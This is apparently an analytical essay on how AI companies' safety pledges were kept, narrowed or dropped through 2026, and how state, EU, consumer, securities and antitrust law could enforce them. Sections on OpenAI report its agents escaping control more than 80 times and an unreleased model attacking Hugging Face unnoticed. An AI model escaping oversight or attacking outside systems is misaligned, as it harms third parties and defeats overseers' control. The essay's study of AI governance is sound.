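The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Ten did. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February, so the deadline probably had some effect. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi missed it. Some had an obvious explanation. Inflection, for example, had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed.

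xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models not yet in development. It promised a final version within three months and took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time.

Whether Google kept its pledge depended on what counted as a "release". In 2023 it had promised the White House a public report on each major new model, including the safety tests. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within a week, but published no report until mid-April. Google explained that the release was "experimental". The first report was short and contained little about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

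Neither set of commitments specifies how soon a report must follow a release, or whether an experimental release counts. It matters more when Google finished its tests. If it had finished by 25 March, the public got the report three weeks late. If it hadn't, people were using a model before Google had fully assessed its risks, which the Seoul signatories had promised not to allow. Google could settle this with a dated copy of the results.

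OpenAI used a similar argument that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

### Anthropic's deadlines and security standard

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Its numerical requirements included testing models at least every three months and leaving a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective training compute, before a dangerous capability.

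A year later, Anthropic reported that its latest evaluations were three days late, that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that those in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The October 2024 version extended the interval to six months and replaced the margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic said the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict such margins reliably.

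Three days hardly matter, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. But outsiders could recognise it only because the policy contained a number. The requirement that replaced the margin, to make "informal estimates" of future progress, is much harder to breach.

Anthropic changed its safety policy twice in 2025, shortly before it first needed the policy's third safety level, ASL-3. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May it changed a footnote about who the ASL-3 security measures had to stop from stealing model weights. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", and defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to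 systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

The main text still listed "internal employees" among the people the standard had to stop. After the change, which Anthropic called "a minor revision", the term covered only employees without access to those systems, who are the least able to steal anything.

The company argued that the model's main danger was helping large numbers of people make weapons. It said these people were more likely to get that help by getting around the public version's safeguards than by stealing the weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is a reasonable argument about biological risk, but it would be less convincing if a single buyer of stolen weights could pass them on to many others.

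Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had not established that the model needed those safeguards but could not rule it out, and its policy required it to treat a model in that position as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic kept its promise to upgrade, but only after narrowing what the upgrade had to achieve. To judge how much the footnote mattered, an auditor would have to know whether Anthropic's security on 13 May would have met the old standard anyway, or whether the company narrowed a requirement it was about to miss.

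### What became of the commitment to pause

The best-known promise in the policy was to stop training if safeguards fell behind. Its wording has changed a great deal.

| Version | Wording | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | If Anthropic's scaling outstrips its ability to follow the safety procedures |
| May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | If a model in training is at least as capable as one that needs the standard |
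| February 2026 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | If Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
| July 2026 | The same, and "we would strongly consider pausing" | The same, with the added words covering all other cases |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 wording of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, the policy's "most significant update yet".

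Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore split the policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following unilaterally".

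Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, according to an appendix. In one, it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up research, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, there is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case and the one Anthropic was worried about.

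The conditions also depend on what Anthropic can find out about its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. If it cannot tell whether a competitor's safeguards work, it has no duty to delay. Even with its wording unchanged, Anthropic's promise could therefore become stricter as verification of other companies improves.

People disagreed about whether this broke a promise or revised one. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was promising to pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong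 said Anthropic's employees had never described the policy to him as conditional on other companies. He argued that Anthropic could have written down such a condition if there had been one, and that the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was "massive".

Both descriptions can be accurate. A company with the right to amend a promise can legitimately change it, but people who relied on the earlier text have still lost something. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to AI companies' safety promises. That loss of trust is part of W, the cost of withdrawing in the inspection game, and it also makes other companies' promises less believable.

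In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that companies could violate voluntary safety policies "without serious repercussions". A reader replied that a company that abandons a commitment looks untrustworthy to regulators and employees, and that large organisations find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy partly supports both views. The company dropped its most famous promise without any formal penalty, but it kept its existing safeguards and added a requirement to publish regular risk reports.

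On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks that no published rule seems to have required. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), no particular incident prompted the delay. More than 100 technical employees moved to other projects, including work on alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

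The six-week delay counts against the argument that a company cannot afford to pause alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. But the delay is much shorter than the open-ended pause in the 2025 policy, which would have lasted until the security was ready. Anthropic can still decide when the delay ends, and outsiders cannot tell whether it will restart because the work is finished or because January has come.

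### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The company has revised the definition three times in 2026.

In February, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed of progress in AI capabilities. The July version of the threshold, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), applies when the company can "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

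Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain, because gains multiply. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace would bring two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July version also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose that pace was ninefold a year and that, without AI tools, progress would now have slowed to threefold. If AI tools keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the pace, because two years of threefold progress now take one. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as met, because progress that merely stays constant may not lead to a runaway acceleration. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it excludes a case that the February wording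 arguably included. The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold.

The next changes came in documents for investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the same paragraph in Anthropic's filings for its sale of shares:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. It also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
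- On 2 November, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until later, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen from current ones. The October sentence about current models was gone.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic reported that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The report doesn't contradict the filing, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

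Companies have good reason to act on expectations, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that caused it is months old, and a company that waits for proof will add its safeguards late. A company that only wanted to avoid obligations also would not declare a threshold met early. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment. Zinner found no announcement of the declaration on the company's news page or policy page, so most people would have learned of it only by comparing long legal documents.

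The threshold's requirements had also changed. Under the May 2025 policy, a model capable of "dramatic acceleration" needed at minimum the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect the weights against theft by states. The 2026 versions include security of roughly that strength only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings. By the time the threshold applied, it therefore required less of Anthropic than it would have 18 months earlier, although the definitions differ and Anthropic might not have counted the old threshold as met.

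On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". The July version of its policy was still current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. On 30 November it had announced a delay, partly to improve the security of its model weights. The old rule would have required something close to that, but Anthropic now decides how much security is enough.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

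OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models from low to critical in several areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was "high" or below.

OpenAI replaced these rules in April 2025. The new version kept only the High and Critical levels and tied each to safeguards instead of a maximum rating. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and planned to handle it through its usage rules. Under a new clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully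 add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI has to announce when it uses its clause, and outsiders can then ask for the evidence. That makes the clause better drafted than critics suggested when they described it as permission to join a race to the bottom. It is also stricter than Anthropic's appendix when nobody knows how careful a rival is, because OpenAI must then keep its safeguards in place, while Anthropic has no duty to delay. Google similarly wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

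In the summer of 2026, OpenAI decided that its safety framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. It had found that its Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models. It had not run such monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

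Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical, and OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its release.

OpenAI admitted that a model had reached its highest risk level, paused some training and added protections, all of which a framework should cause a company to do. But it also began replacing the rules just as they first applied in full. On 28 September, OpenAI described rigorous safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to formalize its new practices. Outsiders have little to hold the company to, because it considers the old text outdated and the new one does not exist yet.

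It was also unclear who would apply the rules. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The cases by outcome

| Promise | What made it testable | What the company did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework | A date | Ten of sixteen published on time | Kept by ten, dropped by six |
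| xAI: final framework in three months | A date | Published after six months | Kept late |
| Google: report on each major model | A release | Published three weeks later, calling the release experimental | Kept late, with a narrower meaning |
| Anthropic: tests every three months | A date | Tested three days late, then doubled the interval | Narrowed |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 security | A threshold | Excluded more insiders, then applied the standard | Narrowed, then kept |
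| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | A threshold | Replaced it with a conditional promise | Dropped as an unconditional promise |
| Anthropic: better internal attacks on its safeguards by January 2027 | A date | Reported success in October 2026 | Kept, on its own assessment |
| Anthropic: respond to AI-accelerated research | A threshold | Declared the threshold met | Open |
| OpenAI: safeguards for a Critical model | A threshold | Declared the threshold met, added safeguards and began a rewrite | Partly kept, text still open |

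None of these pledges became law through the company's own action, though legislators have since made some large developers publish changes to their frameworks.

The clearest success in the table is also one of the most specific promises. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding at least as many ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of doing so by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met the goal by 6 October, based on a comparison with bounties on the biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic can count the goal as met without any outside involvement, but the goal is specific enough to make clear what evidence an auditor would need.

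In April, Anthropic completed two less demanding goals, which were to launch some research projects and to write an internal report. Downs and colleagues would call both shallow, but each would add as much to a count of completed goals as the first.

None of these tests came from new verification technology. METR's access to private data made the dispute over the acceleration threshold much better informed, but the dispute arose because Anthropic had specified a factor of two in writing. Outsiders can check a pledge with a deadline without special technology once the date passes, which is one reason the record contains so many missed deadlines and so little about how well companies guard their model weights.

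### Better knowledge, rivals or convenience

Companies have given three main reasons for changing their pledges: they have learned more, their rivals have not made the same promises, and the old thresholds turned out to be unclear. Critics tend to think companies changed their pledges because keeping them would have been expensive. The text of a revision usually fits both explanations, but other evidence could help distinguish them.

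A company that revised a rule because it had learned something should have records of what it learned, dated before anyone knew that a model was about to trigger the rule. Its revisions should also sometimes make the rules stricter. Anthropic partly meets this second test. It added new capability thresholds in 2024 and 2025. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons so that a model has to replace scarce experts, where before it only had to "significantly help". The new threshold requires more capability, but Anthropic also reduced the level of harm required, from "far beyond" that of Covid-19 to comparable or worse.

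Over the whole period, though, Anthropic mostly tightened its promises to disclose things and loosened its promises to stop, which is what one would expect from a company that finds openness less burdensome than delay. It now has to tell readers when it redacts a risk report, and the trust that elects most of its board can ask for outside reviews. There are exceptions. In July 2026, for example, the company also stopped requiring that all regular-clearance staff see the full risk report, and now requires only that at least 200 employees see it.

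The timing of these changes is harder to interpret. The change to the insider rule came eight days before a release that depended on it. The 2026 rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to show that its models could not do the job of an entry-level researcher, a threshold that the rewrite removed. But the person who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, so one model's results are less likely to have caused it. This also means that for much of that year, Anthropic publicly held to a promise that someone influential inside the company wanted to replace.

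Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for dropping the pause. Outsiders can check this explanation against what Anthropic does later. If it is true, Anthropic should accept a binding pause once its competitors do, and should support laws that impose one on everyone. If it raised new objections once they agreed, the critics would have been right. Internal estimates of what a pause would have cost, and of how soon the old rule would have required one, would be stronger evidence, but only an auditor with access to board papers is likely to see them.

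A company that says a threshold was unclear could test that claim by giving several independent assessors the old wording and the evidence available at the time, without telling them what it had decided. If they disagreed, the threshold really was unclear. If nearly all of them thought a model had crossed it, the company would have a much weaker excuse. The dispute over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the acceleration threshold was close to such a test. METR thought it plausible that they had, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. People who had seen the same private data could not settle the question, so the wording does seem to have been part of the problem in that case.

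## How law turns a checked pledge into a liability

An AI company that breaks a voluntary promise has not necessarily broken any law. In February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause training, members of the public had no contract under which to enforce it. But a promise can gain legal force in two ways. A statute can require companies to follow the policies they publish, as California's has since January 2026. A government, customer or investor can also argue that the promise was a false statement, under laws against deception that are much older than the AI industry.

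To hold a company liable for breaking a safety pledge, someone has to prove what the company did. Better verification helps with that, but whether the proof leads to liability depends on the law.

| Law | What the claimant must prove | Who can bring a case | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company broke its own framework, failed to publish or report something, or made a materially misleading statement | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
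| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company failed to report as required or made a false statement | The state's attorney general; a new state office enforces some duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | The developer failed in its duties for general-purpose models | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
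| US consumer-protection law | A claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and sometimes customers | Varies; up to $10,000 per wilful violation in Florida |
| US securities law | A statement misled investors about something important; many claims also require intent or recklessness | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | For investors' claims, roughly what they lost |

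### California makes companies follow their own rules

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must each publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

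SB 53 leaves the content of the rules to the company. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. A company can also change its rules, and if the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. In 2025, Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It published the change at once, but under SB 53 a company making a similar change could wait until 22 days after the release. The statute does not specify which version binds the company before the new text is published, or how good the justification has to be.

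SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An audit can take away that defence. If a company sincerely announces that its filters cover every product, and an auditor then tells the board that one product has no filter, the company can hardly repeat the claim in good faith. Auditors under the September 2026 White House accord will report to board committees, so their findings could have this effect even if the public never reads them.

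The penalty is small for companies of this size. In the earlier inspection game example, a company gained $50 million by skipping safety tests. Even if it were certain to be caught, a fine under SB 53 would exceed that gain only if a court counted more than 50 violations. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million when they added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits of compliance from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis. The final law requires companies only to describe how they use outside assessors.

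Without compulsory audits, the attorney general depends heavily on people inside the companies. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation. Companies may redact what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, because the theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a foreign government quietly copied a model, the developer would probably have no duty under this law to report it.

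### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI several times of breaking SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported the first accusation in February, days after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it was confident that it had complied.

The accusation in September was easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, but assigned no tiers in the reports on them. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment for loss of control, according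 to Forlini. OpenAI replied that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the new one explains how its practices fit the regulations.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the reports, but the public can't see whether OpenAI assigned them internally. OpenAI may have broken the duty to publish a summary if it assigned them, or the duty to follow its framework if it didn't. The second seems worse when the missing assessment concerns loss of control. The attorney general could find out which happened by asking for dated records. Only he can take the matter to court, and the largest possible penalty would be $3 million if the court counted one violation per model.

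### A regulator in New York and a voluntary code in Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that the original version would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 brought the act much closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

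New York's final RAISE Act requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But it creates an office, paid for by large developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department can write further rules, which could specify what a company must put in its framework. California's law gives no agency a comparable general power to write rules.

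The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. The law, the AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how to meet these duties. Meta declined to sign it that month, but the duties still apply to the company.

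Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can demand documents, access a model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Unlike California's attorney general, the Commission therefore has a verification procedure written into the law. Its fines can also be much larger. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. If that company stood to gain €50 million by skipping tests, a 3.3% chance of being caught and fined the full amount would be enough to deter it. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which gives companies a reason to sign.

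OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four dangers that signatories to the EU code must assess. Under the code, developers send their detailed model reports to the Commission's AI Office but do not have to publish them in full. European officials may therefore see assessments that Californians can't.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

US consumer-protection law applies to claims about almost any product. The FTC has to prove only that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important, not that the company meant to deceive them. It has used this power against broken privacy promises for decades. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken such promises and accepted an order to change its practices, without a fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order. An AI company that broke a safety promise could likewise face an order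 first, then a fine for violating it. But Duball points out that President Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

State attorneys general have been more active. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. The suit has ten counts and seeks damages, penalties and the company's profits from the alleged conduct (PPC Land, 2026). To obtain penalties, Florida has to show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive (OpenClassActions, *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*). In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, and the case is still pending (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

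The suit also cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its compute to controlling very capable AI. Florida alleges that the company provided only 1% to 2%, on older and less powerful chips, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

The two percentages may be shares of different totals, since the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. But even if OpenAI's capacity had doubled by the time it disbanded the team, 2% of the new total would be only 4% of the old one. The four-year schedule, which OpenAI never specified in detail, would be a better defence.

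A court can order OpenAI to hand over the records that would settle both questions. The planning documents from July 2023 could matter more than the chip logs, because a company that makes a sincere promise and later abandons it has not necessarily lied about its intentions. Florida's case on this point would therefore be much stronger if OpenAI had never planned to provide the 20%.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

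California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. His office served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued OpenAI on 16 November.

OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that by OpenAI's own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The office also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. These claims about monitoring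 are specific enough that dated logs could confirm or refute most of them.

The investigation has already revealed that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the company gave Bonta's office and outsiders could not have obtained. But a subpoena does not guarantee full access. Bonta complains that OpenAI otherwise supplied mostly public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI responded that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and cooperated constructively, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

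The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although the unfair competition law also lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the total can be large. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. OpenAI's exposure will depend partly on whether a court counts one violation per statement or one per person misled.

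Bonta's nuisance claim does not depend on a broken promise. He argues that OpenAI endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practice. A private class action over the same attack relies on California's computer-crime law, so it too could be brought against a company that had never mentioned safety. Duball reports that the plaintiffs reject the idea that OpenAI can escape liability because its models acted autonomously.

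### What a company tells investors

Anthropic took on another set of duties in 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. If the registration document for a share sale contains an important false statement, people who bought the shares can recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a safety report, investors usually have to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused their losses.

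Investors' losses can be far larger than a fine under SB 53. If a company sold 100 million shares and the price fell by $5 when the truth came out, buyers could have lost $500 million.

In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court in California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. This may explain a change that Zinner found in Anthropic's wording. Anthropic had warned that it might notice an acceleration in AI research too late, then revised the warning to disclose that this had already happened. Its lawyers would have had good reason to correct the sentence, whatever its safety researchers thought of it.

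Timing also affects how much protection a forecast gets. US law protects public companies from many claims over forecasts that come with proper warnings, but this protection does not cover an initial public offering. Anthropic's statement of 10 November that it had met its acceleration threshold rested on such a forecast. The same statement would have had more protection in a later annual report.

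Outside assessments can also affect what a company may safely tell investors. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration document can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. If a company called a danger "very unlikely" in such a document but omitted that its own auditor disagreed, investors could argue that it had misled them.

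Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, and their interests may differ from the public's. If a company secretly skipped a safety test and its share price never fell, investors would have no losses to recover. Duball notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products. Such a warning helps protect the company from claims by its shareholders without making its models any safer.

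### Why liability rewards vague promises

A company's lawyers will notice that precise promises are easier to break than vague ones. A test on day 95 violates a commitment to test every three months, but probably not a commitment to "regular" tests. OpenAI faced the accusation over missing tiers because it had promised them. Had it promised only to "consider" the four dangers, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. Courts in consumer and securities cases also tend to dismiss general boasts such as "we take safety seriously", because reasonable people do not rely on them.

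Liability can discourage companies from having their pledges checked, as well as from wording them precisely. An auditor's report gives a company knowledge that a court could later hold against it, so managers may prefer a narrow audit, or ask lawyers to commission the review in the hope of keeping it confidential.

A law that punishes broken promises without requiring any particular promise gives companies a clear reason to promise less. The effect is hard to measure. Companies evidently have other reasons to be vague, since Anthropic replaced its numerical safety margin with "informal estimates" in 2024, before SB 53 existed. Promising little also gives a company no advantage against nuisance and computer-crime claims.

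Regulators can reduce this problem by offering a safe harbour, which protects companies from penalties if they meet a stated standard. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This would have spared companies from having to satisfy several regulators separately. But the proposal based protection on signing, and a company can sign a code without following it.

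The California Legislature adopted a narrower version that covers only incident reports. State officials can designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, and a company can choose to follow it instead. If the company then breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53. New York's act also lets its new office approve federal standards for incident reports, according to Davis Polk.

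Guidance could also help with precision. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company or model meets them. New York's regulators could go further and publish examples of commitments they consider specific enough, or treat a short delay more leniently if the company reports it than if the company hides it.

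### Joint promises and antitrust law

Some safety promises make sense only if competitors make them together. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause because it did not want to stop while less careful rivals continued. But an agreement among competitors to develop products more slowly can violate antitrust law, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Competitors often act alike for their own reasons, so the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must present facts that suggest an actual agreement, which means the subscribers will need more than similar speeches. Companies also have broad protection when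 they jointly ask the government for a law, so calling for a compulsory slowdown is much safer than privately arranging one.

A safety motive would not necessarily protect a private agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement on common safety tests would be easier to defend, because companies could still compete on price, quality and speed.

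Verification makes the conflict with antitrust law worse. Companies that have agreed to limit training need to know whether the others are cheating, just as members of a price-fixing cartel do. If they exchanged detailed records of their chips and planned releases, they would also learn a lot about one another's business. An independent checker could reduce this risk by collecting the records itself and telling the companies only whether each had stayed within the limit. That would protect their secrets, but the limit itself could still be unlawful.

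Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department already has a procedure for giving such guidance. Companies describe a plan, and the department states in a letter whether it intends to challenge it. The letter would reassure companies about the government but would not stop customers from suing, and only Congress could give companies firm protection from private suits.

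### What the federal bills would add

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three main proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which competitors may not be free to do by agreement among themselves.

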